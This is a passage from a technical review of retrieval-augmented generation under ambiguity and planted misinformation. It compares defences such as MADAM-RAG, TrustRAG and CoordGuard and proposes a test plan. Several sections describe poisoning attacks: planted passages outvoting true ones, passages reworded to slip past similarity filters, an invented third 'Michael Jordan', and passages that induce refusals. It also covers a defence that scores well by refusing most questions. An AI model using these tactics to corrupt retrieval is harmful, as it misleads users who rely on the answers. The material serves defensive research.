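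For a question about when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate, GPT-4 gave separate dates for Felix Grundy (1829 to 1838) and Joseph R. Grundy (1929 to 1930). Llama 2 7B merged them into one senator who served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829. Lee, Ye and Choi consider merged answers the most problematic kind because they can mislead readers more than incomplete answers do.

They also scored how much of the correct information each response gave, counting an answer only if it was paired with the right entity. When the models received all the relevant passages in one input, none of the five reached 0.5 out of 1. When they received one passage at a time, all of them scored between 0.70 and 0.80. Finding one answer is easier than finding three, but the gap suggests that models confuse the entities when they read the passages together. An ordinary search also returned an average of only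 1.2 relevant passages in its top five results, so even a model that read them perfectly would have missed many answers.

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) joins a genuine text to an altered version that supports a different answer, and it scores reporting a conflict as the right response. Wang, Prasad and colleagues reused 1,000 of these questions but treated each as having a single correct answer. Because each answer has one text supporting it, the model can't choose by counting texts and has to rely on its memory or on clues in the wording.

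RAMDocs, which Wang, Prasad and colleagues released in April 2025, combines both problems. It has 500 questions from AmbigDocs, each with one to three valid answers (2.20 on average). One to three passages support each valid answer. The team added up to two false passages, made by replacing the correct answer with a wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality passages. The average question has 5.53 passages, of which 3.84 support a valid answer, 0.61 are false and 1.08 are irrelevant or low-quality.

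A response passes only if it includes every valid answer and none of the false ones, so "1963" alone fails, as does "1963, 1956 and 1998". Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that most of the questions have more than one valid answer, so a system that always gives one answer fails most of them.

The scoring is lenient in that it doesn't check whether each answer is matched to the right person, so Llama 2 7B's merged answer about Senator Grundy would pass.

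### One agent per passage

To handle ambiguity and false passages together, the same team built MADAM-RAG, in which several copies of one language model debate the answer:

1. Each retrieved passage goes to a separate agent, which is one copy of the model. The agent reads only the question q and its own passage dᵢ, and writes an answer with an explanation: rᵢ = Lᵢ(q, dᵢ).
2. An aggregator, another call to the model, reads all the agents' responses. It writes a joint answer y, which may list several answers, and an explanation e.
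3. In the next round, each agent receives y and e along with its passage, and either keeps its answer or revises it: rᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ = Lᵢ(q, dᵢ, y⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, e⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾).
4. The aggregator combines the new responses.
5. The debate stops when every agent has kept its answer from the previous round, or after three rounds. The aggregator's latest answer is final.

An implementation should probably compare only the short answers in step 5, since a model rarely words an explanation the same way twice.

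In the Jordan example, the agents with the 1963 and 1956 passages find that their passages describe different men, so both keep their answers. The agent with the 1998 passage cannot justify its date against the others, and the aggregator leaves that date out.

MADAM-RAG isolates passages in the first round, much as RobustRAG does. But from the second round on, every agent receives the aggregator's summary, so a claim from a planted passage can reach all of them. MADAM-RAG also has no separate recall step, so the model's own knowledge enters only through the agents' and aggregator's responses.

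Most of the benefit comes from the aggregator. On FaithEval with Llama 3.3 70B, the full system scored 43.1%, compared with 24.1% when the team simply joined the agents' final answers together. With the aggregator but only one round, it scored 37.8%. (The paper gives 30% for one round without the aggregator, but its other figures imply 3%, which makes more sense, because a joined list would nearly always include the false answer.)

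### Astute RAG gains on one test and loses on the other

The team compared MADAM-RAG with Astute RAG, plain RAG and the model's memory alone. These are the percentages of responses that passed the strict scoring:

| Model | Test set | Memory alone | Plain RAG | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | FaithEval | 26.7 | 27.3 | 37.1 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AmbigDocs | 4.3 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 58.2 |
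| Llama 3.3 70B | RAMDocs | 5.8 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | FaithEval | 26.4 | 38.5 | 44.6 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | AmbigDocs | 1.8 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | RAMDocs | 4.2 | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | FaithEval | 31.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | AmbigDocs | 1.0 | 51.5 | 15.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | RAMDocs | 2.5 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |

With every model, Astute RAG beat plain RAG on FaithEval and lost to it on AmbigDocs. Picking a single answer can't fully explain the loss, because the team had changed Astute RAG's last instruction for this comparison to "select all accurate and well-supported answers". The model may still have judged that a person with only one passage wasn't "well-supported", or left that person out when it summarised the groups.

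The prompts also put Astute RAG at a disadvantage. Those for plain RAG and for MADAM-RAG's aggregator included the Michael Jordan question as a worked example, with both valid years listed and 1998 rejected, while Astute RAG's prompt had no example. Worked examples can help a lot, since Lee, Ye and Choi found that two of them raised GPT-4's share of complete answers by 20 points, to 58%. Part of Astute RAG's loss on AmbigDocs may therefore come from the missing example. Wang and colleagues' own finding that Astute RAG improved longer answers to ambiguous questions suggests it can cope with ambiguity in some settings.

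All the GPT-4o mini scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests that the team tested it on only 200 questions. Even with so few questions, the fall from 51.5% to 15.0% is far too large to be chance, but MADAM-RAG's three-point lead over plain RAG on RAMDocs could be. With Llama, its lead on RAMDocs is nine questions out of 500. Its 29-question lead with Qwen is more convincing.

The low RAMDocs scores partly reflect the all-or-nothing rule. On F1, which gives credit for partly correct lists, MADAM-RAG already scored 68.6 out of 100 after one round with Llama.

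No later score under the strict rule appears to beat 34.4%. In November 2026, Lee, Eo and colleagues reported 14.0% to 22.8% for five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, given up to five passages. None was a current frontier model. Asking for every supported answer raised Mistral-7B's scores by only one to three points. Scoring each passage's relevance first helped a little on average, but sampling the answer three times and voting did not help Mistral-7B.

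*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) uses RAMDocs for a different task, in which newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had to remove contradictory snippets. Judging all the snippets at once tended to discard too much evidence, and locating the conflicts step by step preserved more of it.

Reading passages separately may also work less well on ordinary prose. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapts the idea to a Chinese-English test set based on RAMDocs. The system beat single-call methods on the original text, which was so regular that a simple set of rules could extract every answer. When the researchers made the text more natural, the system did worse than those methods. It mainly struggled to extract the right answer from each passage, and an aggregator can't recover an answer that an agent missed.

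### When a right answer has only one passage

Web pages rarely cover two people of the same name equally. To measure the effect of this imbalance, Wang, Prasad and colleagues took 200 RAMDocs questions with two right answers, kept one passage for the first answer and varied the number for the second from one to three. They used Llama 3.3 70B and left out all false and irrelevant passages, but lifted this restriction in a separate test of misinformation.

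Plain RAG and Astute RAG both did worse as the number of passages supporting each right answer became more unequal, with plain RAG falling by up to 8%. Every added passage was true and relevant, but more evidence for one right answer made the models more likely to omit the other. MADAM-RAG's accuracy fell less, probably because the agent with the lone passage reports its answer no matter how many passages support the other. The imbalance still reaches the aggregator, which receives three responses for one answer and one for the other.

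This is a problem for any rule based on counting, because a lone planted passage and the only page about the professor both have a count of one. To tell them apart, the system has to identify what each passage is about.

### One answer or several

Ambiguous names are only one reason for sources to differ. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, had experts examine Google results for 458 questions, and proposed a suitable response for each kind of disagreement:

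| Why the sources differ | Questions | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| No real conflict | 161 | Answer directly |
| Several compatible answers | 115 | Combine them |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Summarise the views neutrally |
| Some sources are out of date | 62 | Prefer the recent ones |
| Some sources are false | 5 | Ignore the false ones |

The researchers chose questions likely to produce disagreement, so these numbers don't show how common each kind is in everyday searches.

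For disputed matters, such as whether fasting benefits people with diabetes, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a suitable response only 36.2% of the time with an ordinary prompt. It often presented only one view or leaned heavily towards one. When the model first had to name the kind of conflict, the figure rose to 73.3%, and when the researchers supplied the correct kind, it reached 87.9%. On questions without a conflict, the extra step reduced suitable responses slightly, from 78.4% to 74.7%. Even the best model identified the kind of conflict correctly only 65.3% of the time, and a model that mistakes a falsehood for a dispute will present the falsehood as a respectable view.

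An operator could have the system handle agreement groups according to how they differ. If the groups concern different people, places or meanings, the system should return each answer with its sources and say which person, place or meaning it refers to. If they concern the same fact about the same person, it should choose one answer or say that the evidence doesn't settle the question. If the matter is disputed, it should attribute each view to its sources and not treat the number of pages as a measure of merit. Where a product has room for only one answer, naming the person adds only a few words and prevents most of the confusion, since "the basketball player Michael Jordan was born in 1963" is true even if the user meant the professor.

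Automatic checks such as *ConflictScore* (2026) can help with disputed matters by finding confidently stated claims in a response that at least one source supports and at least one contradicts. In *Benchmarking LLM’s Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, Yuan (2026) tested how well models group conflicting answers from real web pages and cover each answer and the reasons for it. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had substantial gaps.

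Returning every supported answer also makes an attack easier, because a false answer only has to look like another valid one rather than beat the true ones. For example, an attacker could plant a page about an invented Michael Jordan, such as a Canadian curler born in 1998. That page would contradict neither the basketball player's page nor the professor's, so a system that sorts passages by person would list the curler as a third Michael Jordan.

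## Results against coordinated misinformation

A search collection may hold millions of passages, but the model usually reads only five or ten of them. An attacker who adds three passages to a collection of ten million controls 0.00003% of it, but 60% of what the model reads if the retriever puts all three in a list of five. This can easily happen because the retriever ranks passages by how well they match the question, and the attacker wrote those three to answer that question.

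CoordGuard (Li et al.) measured how often planted passages reach the model. It ran 1,000 queries from Natural Questions four times, with three planted passages per query and room for five passages in the model's input. At least one planted passage reached the top five for 94.1% of the targeted queries, and all three did for 52.9%.

These figures come from a set-up that gave the attacker an advantage. A keyword search picked 50 candidate passages and an embedding model then chose the best five, but Li and colleagues inserted the planted passages directly among the 50 candidates. When the planted passages also had to get through the keyword search, at least one reached the model for 76.6% of queries, and all three did for only 19.9%. These results are probably the better guide to an attack on a whole collection.

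Planted passages formed a majority less often than in the first set-up, but the undefended system was not much safer when at least one was retrieved. It gave the attacker's answer on 51.3% of those queries, compared with 57.6% in the first set-up. Over all targeted queries, the rate was about 39%, compared with 54.7%.

### Voting fails before the attacker has a majority

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG have the model answer from each passage separately, and their guarantees depend on honest passages outnumbering planted ones. In Li and colleagues' main test, attacks against both succeeded 22.8% of the time when one planted passage reached the model, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. In a separate test, attacks against undefended RAG succeeded 48.4%, 54.3% and 57.8% of the time. The two defenses therefore prevented about half of the attacks that used one passage, and almost none that used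 two or three.

Two planted passages out of five can outvote the correct ones because some of the other three are usually irrelevant. In the *Chipmunks* example, if two passages name Zachary Levi, one names Jason Lee and two mention neither, Levi wins by two votes to one. This doesn't contradict the guarantees, which require a sufficient lead among the passages that produce an answer.

The increase from 22.8% to 59.1% may partly reflect harder questions. When all three planted passages reach the top five, the query may have little good material to compete with them. Li and colleagues checked for this by changing only the number of planted passages and keeping the queries and honest passages the same, but they report this check for undefended RAG and CoordGuard, not for the voting methods. They also reduced both voting methods to a plain vote on short answers, so the two gave the same answer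 every time. This simplification leaves out RobustRAG's keyword threshold and ReliabilityRAG's advantage on long answers.

Voting also lowered clean accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6%. Under attack, Qwen2.5-7B was 14.9% accurate with voting, slightly below the 15.5% it achieved without reading any passages. A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, did little better with its reasoning mode switched off, and attacks succeeded 47.7% of the time with voting and 52.8% without. On HotpotQA, where answers need facts from several passages, voting was slightly worse than no defence, with attacks succeeding 75.1% of the time against 73.5%.

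Longer lists make it harder for planted passages to form a majority. When the model read 20 passages, still with three planted, attacks succeeded 20.5% of the time against RobustRAG and 51.7% against undefended RAG. But undefended clean accuracy fell from 32.8% with five passages to 20.4% with 20, and an attacker who knows the list is longer can plant more pages. A single planted passage can also succeed, and *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) found that each of the five defences it tested let some attacks through.

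### How the methods compare as the planted share rises

TrustRAG first removes groups of suspiciously similar passages, then has the model compare the remaining passages with its own knowledge. Zhou and colleagues compared TrustRAG with other defences by planting one to five passages per question in a system that retrieves five, settings they call 20% to 100%. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, with accuracy first and attack success second, both in percent.

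| Method | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended RAG | 26 / 73 | 4 / 93 | 3 / 97 | 2 / 98 | 2 / 98 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 51 / 27 | 37 / 46 | 23 / 63 | 15 / 75 | 11 / 83 |
| InstructRAG | 58 / 37 | 51 / 45 | 40 / 56 | 38 / 56 | 27 / 69 |
| Astute RAG | 77 / 11 | 69 / 18 | 68 / 19 | 64 / 24 | 61 / 29 |
| TrustRAG | 82 / 9 | 83 / 1 | 84 / 1 | 85 / 1 | 83 / 2 |

Astute RAG lost 16 points of accuracy between the lowest and highest settings, while RobustRAG lost 40. TrustRAG's accuracy barely changed. Attacks on it succeeded most often with a single planted passage, because its filter is designed to let lone passages through to the second stage.

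With about 100 questions per collection, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the gap between Astute RAG and RobustRAG is far too large to be. The order was the same on HotpotQA, where attack success at the 100% setting was 41% for Astute RAG and 89% for RobustRAG.

### What memory contributes

Much of the gap between Astute RAG and RobustRAG probably comes from the passage that Astute RAG has the model write from memory. The attacker can't control that passage, and it was often right, since Llama could answer 70% of these questions unaided. RobustRAG's keyword method has no such passage, so if most of the retrieved passages lead to the attacker's answer, the final call to the model receives mostly the attacker's keywords.

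The models' own knowledge did not fully protect Astute RAG from misinformation. At the 100% setting, neither model scored higher with Astute RAG than without retrieval. Llama scored 61%, nine points lower than it did without retrieval, and GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored 76% either way.

The two methods differ in other ways, so this comparison alone can't establish how much memory matters. Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence by removing parts of TrustRAG one at a time. These are the results for Llama on Natural Questions, again with accuracy first:

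| Version of TrustRAG | 20% | 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 82 / 9 | 83 / 2 |
| Without the recalled passage | 50 / 34 | 75 / 3 |
| Without the similarity filter | 69 / 18 | 55 / 39 |

The filter tends to miss a single planted passage, so the recalled passage matters most in that case. The filter matters most when the attacker plants five. Without the filter, TrustRAG sets one recalled text against several planted ones, much as Astute RAG does, and fails in a similar way. This fits the earlier odds calculation, in which an attacker could cancel a recollection by planting one or two more pages.

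TrustRAG worked better with larger models, which contain more knowledge. At the 100% setting on MS MARCO, attacks succeeded 23% of the time with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 12% with 3 billion, 5% with 8 billion and 4% with 70 billion. Accuracy rose from 50% with the smallest model to 89% with the largest. Larger models also follow instructions better, so knowledge may not account for all the improvement.

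### Two oddities in the published tables

In TrustRAG's tables for Llama, Astute RAG's row for MS MARCO is identical to InstructRAG's row for HotpotQA. All eleven numbers match, from 26% accuracy and 73% attack success at the 100% setting to 83% accuracy with nothing planted. The latest version of the paper still contains this duplicate. It is almost certainly a copying error, and nothing indicates which row is the original, so neither is reliable. On HotpotQA, RobustRAG's results with two, one and no planted passages are also the same for GPT-4o as for Mistral-Nemo. The Natural Questions rows above don't contain duplicates like these.

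The other odd result is that Llama scored 83% with TrustRAG when "100%" of the passages were planted, but only 70% without retrieval. The passages are very unlikely to have added 13 points if all five were false.

This is partly because the percentages count the passages the researchers planted, many of which never reached the model. Zhou and colleagues report how many did in a test with Mistral-Nemo, whose TrustRAG scores match those in the main comparison. At the 100% setting, planted passages made up 48% of the passages the model received on Natural Questions and 36% on MS MARCO. The rest were not planted and could have supplied some right answers.

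That can't explain the HotpotQA results, where planted passages filled 98.6% of the places. GPT-4o scored 64% there without retrieval and 81% with TrustRAG. It scored 82% with only the first stage, whose filter removed nearly every planted passage and left the model almost nothing to read. The 18-point gain over no retrieval suggests that the prompts drew out fuller answers, or that the scoring favoured them. Chance may have contributed, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

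The retrieved shares also conflict with the result for undefended Llama. They imply that a single planted passage reached the model on only 54% of the Natural Questions items, yet Llama gave the attacker's answer on 73%. Retrieval doesn't depend on which model answers, so either the shares don't apply to the Llama test or Llama often gave the false answer without seeing the planted passage.

The percentages in the comparison are therefore best read as a measure of the attacker's effort. If the figures for retrieved passages are right, an average of 2.4 of the five passages retrieved at the 100% setting on Natural Questions were planted, just under half. HotpotQA is the better test of what happens when most of the retrieved passages are planted, and Astute RAG's accuracy there fell to 48% with Llama.

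### Why another team found TrustRAG weaker

Li and colleagues re-ran TrustRAG with three planted passages and found that it cut the attack success rate from 57.6% to 27.0%. Zhou and colleagues, who developed TrustRAG, had reported a rate of 1% in a comparable test.

Most of the gap appears before memory comes into play. After the similarity filter alone, attack success was 31.3% in the rerun and 3% in the original test. Two differences in the set-up probably account for much of this:

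- Many queries in the rerun had fewer than three planted passages in the top five. Of those with at least one, about 44% had only one or two, and a lone passage usually gets past the filter.
- The two teams used different planted passages. TrustRAG removes a suspicious group only if its members share enough wording, and the passages in the original test shared a lot. Zhou and colleagues also tried more varied passages on HotpotQA with Mistral-Nemo. After filtering, these still filled 50% of the places, compared with 1% for the usual ones, and final attack success rose from 4% to 18%.

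Zhou and colleagues argue that attackers face a trade-off, because varied passages get past the filter but are less able to mislead the model. Their results on Natural Questions give this some support, since varied passages filled only 29% of the places and attack success was 8%. On HotpotQA, varied passages filled 88% of the places before filtering, so the trade-off was much weaker. Accuracy was still 74%, which suggests that the second stage made up for much of what the filter missed.

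The second stage added little in the rerun because Qwen, without seeing any passage, answered only 15.5% of the queries correctly. It gave the attacker's answer almost as often (13.8%), probably because Li and colleagues had used the same model to generate the false answers.

Both results can be correct. The original test roughly shows how TrustRAG performs when the model knows the subject and the planted passages share much of their wording. The rerun is a better guide to obscure questions, although Li and colleagues compared TrustRAG with their own system and used a small model.

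### When the model does not know the answer

A low attack success rate on questions the model can't answer may make a defense look safer than it is. When set to always remove the most suspicious group, CoordGuard had an attack success rate of 13.8% on the queries Qwen got wrong from memory, slightly lower than its 16.7% overall. The filter doesn't rely on the model's knowledge, so it can remove planted passages on any subject. But its overall results showed that it mostly prevents the attacker's answer without getting the model to give the right one.

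One remedy would be to use memory when the model knows the answer and filtered passages when it doesn't. Li and colleagues tested this with a router that was told which questions the model could answer. Accuracy under attack rose from 21.6% to 28.2%. A real system would have to work this out for itself, and the two signals they tried barely helped:

| How the system decides when to use memory | Accuracy under attack |
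|---|---|
| Never uses it | 21.6% |
| Probability the model gives its own answer | 21.8% |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 21.9% |
| Told which questions the model can answer | 28.2% |

Agreement among samples was the more informative signal, but it was still unreliable. On average, 89% of Qwen's samples gave the most common answer on questions it could answer, compared with 67% on questions it couldn't. A small model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer, so repetition is only weak evidence that an answer is correct. Larger models may be easier to route, but this test did not include any.

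### False documents alongside two right answers

On the RAMDocs test set, even a large model's memory helps little. Wang, Prasad and colleagues selected 200 questions with two right answers each, such as the birth years of two people with the same name. They included one passage supporting each right answer, then added one, two or three that promoted a false answer. When they added three, three of the five passages supported the false answer and only one supported each right answer.

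With Llama 3.3 70B, the accuracy of plain RAG and Astute RAG each fell by 46% as the false passages were added. MADAM-RAG, in which a separate copy of the model generates arguments for each passage, also lost accuracy but scored highest at every level of misinformation. Swapping names or other details in ordinary web text was enough to cause these losses.

On Natural Questions, Astute RAG stayed far more accurate than undefended RAG. Here it lost as much accuracy as undefended RAG, probably because a response has to include both right answers to pass. Without retrieval, Llama passed only 5.8% of the full test set, because it tended to give only one answer. It may well have had information about one of the two people, but a recalled passage about the basketball player Michael Jordan doesn't support the professor's birth year. The professor's only passage then looks weaker than the three false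 ones.

Zhou and colleagues report that TrustRAG scored 39.6% on the full RAMDocs set with the same model. If they used the same strict scoring, this beats MADAM-RAG's 34.4%, which the previous section gave as the best score so far. This is surprising because TrustRAG's prompt tells the model to leave out conflicting documents, which could easily lead it to discard a second right answer. Zhou and colleagues do not explain how TrustRAG avoids this.

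### When no honest source contradicts the claim

In all of these tests, the collection or the model's memory contained a right answer to at least some questions. Sometimes neither source contains one, for example when the subject is too new or too obscure for the model to have learned about it and only the attacker's pages address the question.

Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, tested AI agents that look up public write-ups about software vulnerabilities, planting one false write-up in each test. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three well-known vulnerabilities, which it already knew a lot about. It accepted the false claims about seven of eight vulnerabilities that became public after its training data ended. In the eighth case, it knew enough about the software to reject a claim that an older model had accepted.

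Two other leading models, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, had the same weakness. When no correct write-up was available, they accepted the false claim in all nine practice challenges they received. Better models may reject more false claims because they know more, but better reasoning can't supply a fact that is missing from both the model's memory and its input.

Park and colleagues sort claims into three levels by whether the agent can check them against material in front of it, against its own knowledge, or not at all. They report that agents almost always accept claims they can't check. That finding is partly circular, because they used the observed results to help assign real vulnerabilities to levels. The contrast between well-known and recent vulnerabilities doesn't depend on those labels, but it is based on only 11 cases.

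Comparing several documents substantially reduced the acceptance of false claims when at least one document was correct. When no correct document existed, further searching only returned more weak or false material. Grouping passages by agreement has the same limit, because every group that answers the question may come from the attacker. Removing suspicious groups doesn't solve this, because if every retrieved passage is false, any that the filter keeps are false too. When Li and colleagues planted five passages for the five available places, attacks against CoordGuard succeeded 38.3% of the time, compared with 17.9% when they planted three.

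In the security tests, Park and colleagues got better results with another instruction, which told the agent to separate claims it could verify from those it couldn't. In five cases where the agent had always accepted the false claim, this reduced acceptance to zero or nearly zero. However, the agent could consult the software's source code, and a system answering a question about a person or a company seldom has anything comparable.

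For such questions, the system can decline to answer or say where the claim comes from. Asked whether Daejon Love played for the 49ers, it could have answered that several social media profiles described him as a player, but that the official roster did not list him and no independent source confirmed the claim. That answer would have been accurate even though the system could not find out who had written the profiles.

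## Costs and tests before relying on such a system

Most of these defences call the model more than once per question, which adds time and expense. For RobustRAG, published estimates of the added time range from 1.16 to 12.1 times the running time of plain RAG. The higher figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who timed several methods with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions from each of three collections:

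| Method | Model calls per question | Running time (plain RAG = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, similarity filter only | 1 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| InstructRAG | 1 | 1.4 to 3.4 |
| Astute RAG | 3 | 1.7 to 2.0 |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 3 | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 11 | 11.2 to 12.1 |

Astute RAG can require fewer calls than this, since Wang and colleagues' default setting needs only two. The call that produces the recalled passage uses only the question, so it can run during the search.

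### Why the timings for RobustRAG differ

Xiang and colleagues report that RobustRAG takes 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as plain RAG. The 1.16 figure is for the token-by-token method, whereas Zhou and colleagues timed the keyword method. When Xiang and colleagues tested the keyword method on short answers, it took 2.77 times as long as plain RAG with one worked example in the prompt and 3.65 times as long with four.

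That leaves a factor of three or four, which probably comes from how the calls ran. With ten passages, the keyword method makes ten independent calls, then an eleventh that answers from the surviving keywords. Software can send the first ten at once, so the user waits roughly as long as two calls take. Zhou and colleagues don't say how they ran theirs, but their total time divided by eleven is 1.02 to 1.10 times that of a plain RAG call, about what one would expect if the calls ran one after another. They may also have used more passages than in their main tests, which retrieved five and would have needed only six calls.

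Running calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost. Suppose there are ten passages of 100 tokens each, and the instructions and worked examples take another 400. Plain RAG processes 1,400 tokens. RobustRAG processes about 5,400 because it repeats the instructions and examples with every passage. With no worked examples and 50 tokens of instructions, the totals fall to 1,050 for plain RAG and about 1,550 for RobustRAG. Xiang and colleagues suggest training the model to work without examples, or using software that processes the repeated text only once.

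CoordGuard adds far less delay because it compares embeddings and makes no extra calls to the language model. Li and colleagues measured a median of about 33 milliseconds per question, and less than 70 milliseconds for 95% of questions. Computing the embeddings takes most of that time, and comparing them takes about 1.3 milliseconds. The larger drawback is that CoordGuard loses correct answers when it removes legitimate passages.

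### A test plan

Results in the earlier sections varied so much with the model, the questions and the planted passages that operators should run their own tests, with their own collection and retriever:

1. Ask the model each question several times without passages, and sort the questions into those it knows and those it doesn't.
2. Plant passages in the model's input, from none up to every place in the list, keeping the question and the remaining honest passages the same.
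3. Run the defended system, plain RAG and the model alone on the same questions.
4. Record each response as correct, the attacker's answer, another error or a refusal.

A second round should add the planted passages to the collection and let the retriever find them, since many may never reach the model.

Runs with nothing planted measure clean accuracy. They also show how often the system gives the attacker's answer without an attack, which could otherwise be mistaken for attack success. In Li and colleagues' controlled test, the undefended system gave that answer 6.4% of the time with nothing planted, presumably because the false answers were plausible mistakes. With CoordGuard, the rate was 6.7% with two planted passages and 8.1% with three, so the defense had removed nearly all of the attack's effect.

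When every retrieved passage is planted, the best possible result depends on whether the model can answer correctly from memory. If it can, a good system gives that answer. If it can't, the best the system can do is refuse. An average over both kinds of question would hide the failure of a system that repeats the attacker's answer whenever the model can't answer from memory.

Testers also need a rule for responses that give two answers. On HotpotQA, about 22% of the undefended system's responses contained both the correct answer and the attacker's. Li and colleagues' main scoring counted each of these as both a correct answer and a successful attack. A stricter rule would count such a response as correct only if it clearly rejects the false answer.

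### Why refusals need their own column

Researchers usually count a refusal as a failed attack, so a system can reach an attack success rate of zero by answering nothing. He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, came close to this with a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. LightRAG, the software behind it, draws on passages and on a graph of facts extracted from the documents. The study tested three defences:

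- A retrieval filter favours passages from documents on an approved list, which in practice kept every planted passage out.
- A graph check compares numbers in the graph with a table of official values.
- A final check compares each sentence of the answer with its cited evidence. Unless the evidence clearly supports the sentence, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original document.

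None of these groups passages by agreement, but the scoring problem applies to any defence. The attack planted five passages for each of 72 questions, and each question ran three times. The published rates imply these counts out of 216 responses:

| Defence | Correct | Attacker's answer | Other error | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 34 | 91 | 0 |
| Retrieval filter | 185 | 5 | 26 | 0 |
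| Final check | 10 | 10 | 40 | 156 |
| All three | 36 | 0 | 8 | 172 |

The retrieval filter had an attack success rate of 2.3%, answered every question and got about 86% right. All three defences together had an attack success rate of zero, but they answered only 20% of the questions and got 17% of all questions right, less than half the score of the undefended system. The full combination's accuracy looks much better, at 82%, if only the questions it answered are counted. The final check withheld answers only because it couldn't confirm them and never identified a contradiction in this test, so the zero rate didn't come from recognising falsehoods.

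The full combination's refusals do not make it the best choice at any penalty for wrong answers, even for questions about a fire escape, where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −L. The retrieval filter then scores 185 − 31L, and the full combination scores 36 − 8L. The combination scores higher only if L is above about 6.5, but both scores are then negative, so it would be better to refuse every question.

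Sometimes an attacker wants the model to refuse. Zhou and colleagues tested single planted passages designed to make the model decline to answer, for example by saying that the context doesn't provide enough information. These succeeded on 20% to 23% of questions without a defence and on 0% to 2% with TrustRAG. In a test like this, refusals caused by the attack should count as successes for the attacker.

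### Tests with newly changed facts

A true update can look exactly like an attack, because a few new pages agree with one another but contradict both the older pages and the model's outdated knowledge. The new pages may even come from a single source, if they all rewrite one press release. A defence that works well against planted passages may therefore do badly on news, and tests built only from settled facts won't reveal this.

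A fair test pairs true updates with false ones. For each question, the tester finds a fact that changed after the model's training, then writes a false update in the same style and with the same number of passages. The tester then compares how often the system accepts the true updates with how often it accepts the false ones. A system that accepts both at the same rate, whether 90% or 10%, is not distinguishing between them. The test should also include genuine passages that agree in different words, which lowered GuardRAG's accuracy by 18 points.

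The study by He included a genuine 2026 amendment to the fire-safety guidance and 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered three questions correctly without the amendment and 16 when the amendment was in the collection and on the approved list. It answered 17 correctly when the amendment was in the collection but not on the list, although the filter should have excluded the new text.

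The filter blocked the amendment's passages, but the text still reached the model through descriptions in the graph, which the filter doesn't cover. Planted text could reach the model the same way. In a system without a graph, the filter would presumably have left accuracy near three out of 20. Testers should therefore save everything the model receives, since a good score can come from text that bypassed the filter.

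False amendments were harder to catch. The study included three invented notices, and all 18 responses repeated the invented value as current. The scoring still marked ten of them correct because they also contained the official value. All six responses about guarding at roof edges passed, although they included the false claim that an amendment had lowered the required height from 1,100 mm to 1,000 mm. Scoring has to consider which value a reader would act on, as well as whether the official value appears.

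### An attacker who knows the defence

Attackers may learn how a defence works, so testers should adapt their attacks to it and also attack each part separately. In He's tests, the adapted attacks all failed against the three defences together, but the retrieval filter had removed every planted passage, so the other two defences were hardly tested. A second run used only the final check, which refused about 98% of the questions under the ordinary attack and left almost no answers in which an attack could succeed. The adapted attacks were also weak, because the attacker never used the checker's verdicts to revise a passage.

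Li and colleagues gave their attacker more help by choosing passages that misled the model while keeping CoordGuard's suspicion score low. A simpler version of this attack only lowered the score. It did not increase attack success when the filter's threshold was set at the 80th percentile of clean questions, where success was 30.3%, compared with 34.8% before the attacker adapted. At the 95th percentile, the filter acted on only 13% of attacked questions, down from 33%, and attack success reached 50.5%. An operator who raises the threshold to protect clean accuracy therefore has to repeat the attack at that setting.

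In another test, the planted passages supported the same false answer with different arguments. This raised the attack's success rate against the undefended system from 55.8% to 67.8%, but the rate stayed at about 15% with CoordGuard, which does not use the passages' claims.

### How many questions, and when to repeat the tests

If no attack succeeds in n tests, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is 3% after 100 tests, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 tests with no successful attack. Each combination of planted passages and model knowledge needs its own set of tests.

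The same system can also give different results from one run to the next. In one study, restarting it changed the outcome on eight of 72 questions, more than the smallest difference a paired test could detect, which was five questions even in the best case. Comparisons should therefore run in the same session, with several repeats.

CoordGuard's threshold also depends on a sample of clean questions. Li and colleagues describe a version that lets the operator choose directly what share of clean questions the filter may affect. For each new question, it calculates:

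p = (1 + number of clean questions with an equal or higher score) ÷ (n + 1)

Here n is the number of clean questions in the sample. The filter acts when p is at or below the chosen share. With a sample of 500 questions and a chosen share of 10%, it acted on 9.6% of new clean questions and 51% of attacked ones, and 32.5% of attacks succeeded. This works only while users' questions resemble the sample. Li and colleagues recommend monitoring how often the filter acts and recalibrating after any change to the retriever, the embedding model, the collection or the number of passages.

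### Choosing a method and deciding when to decline

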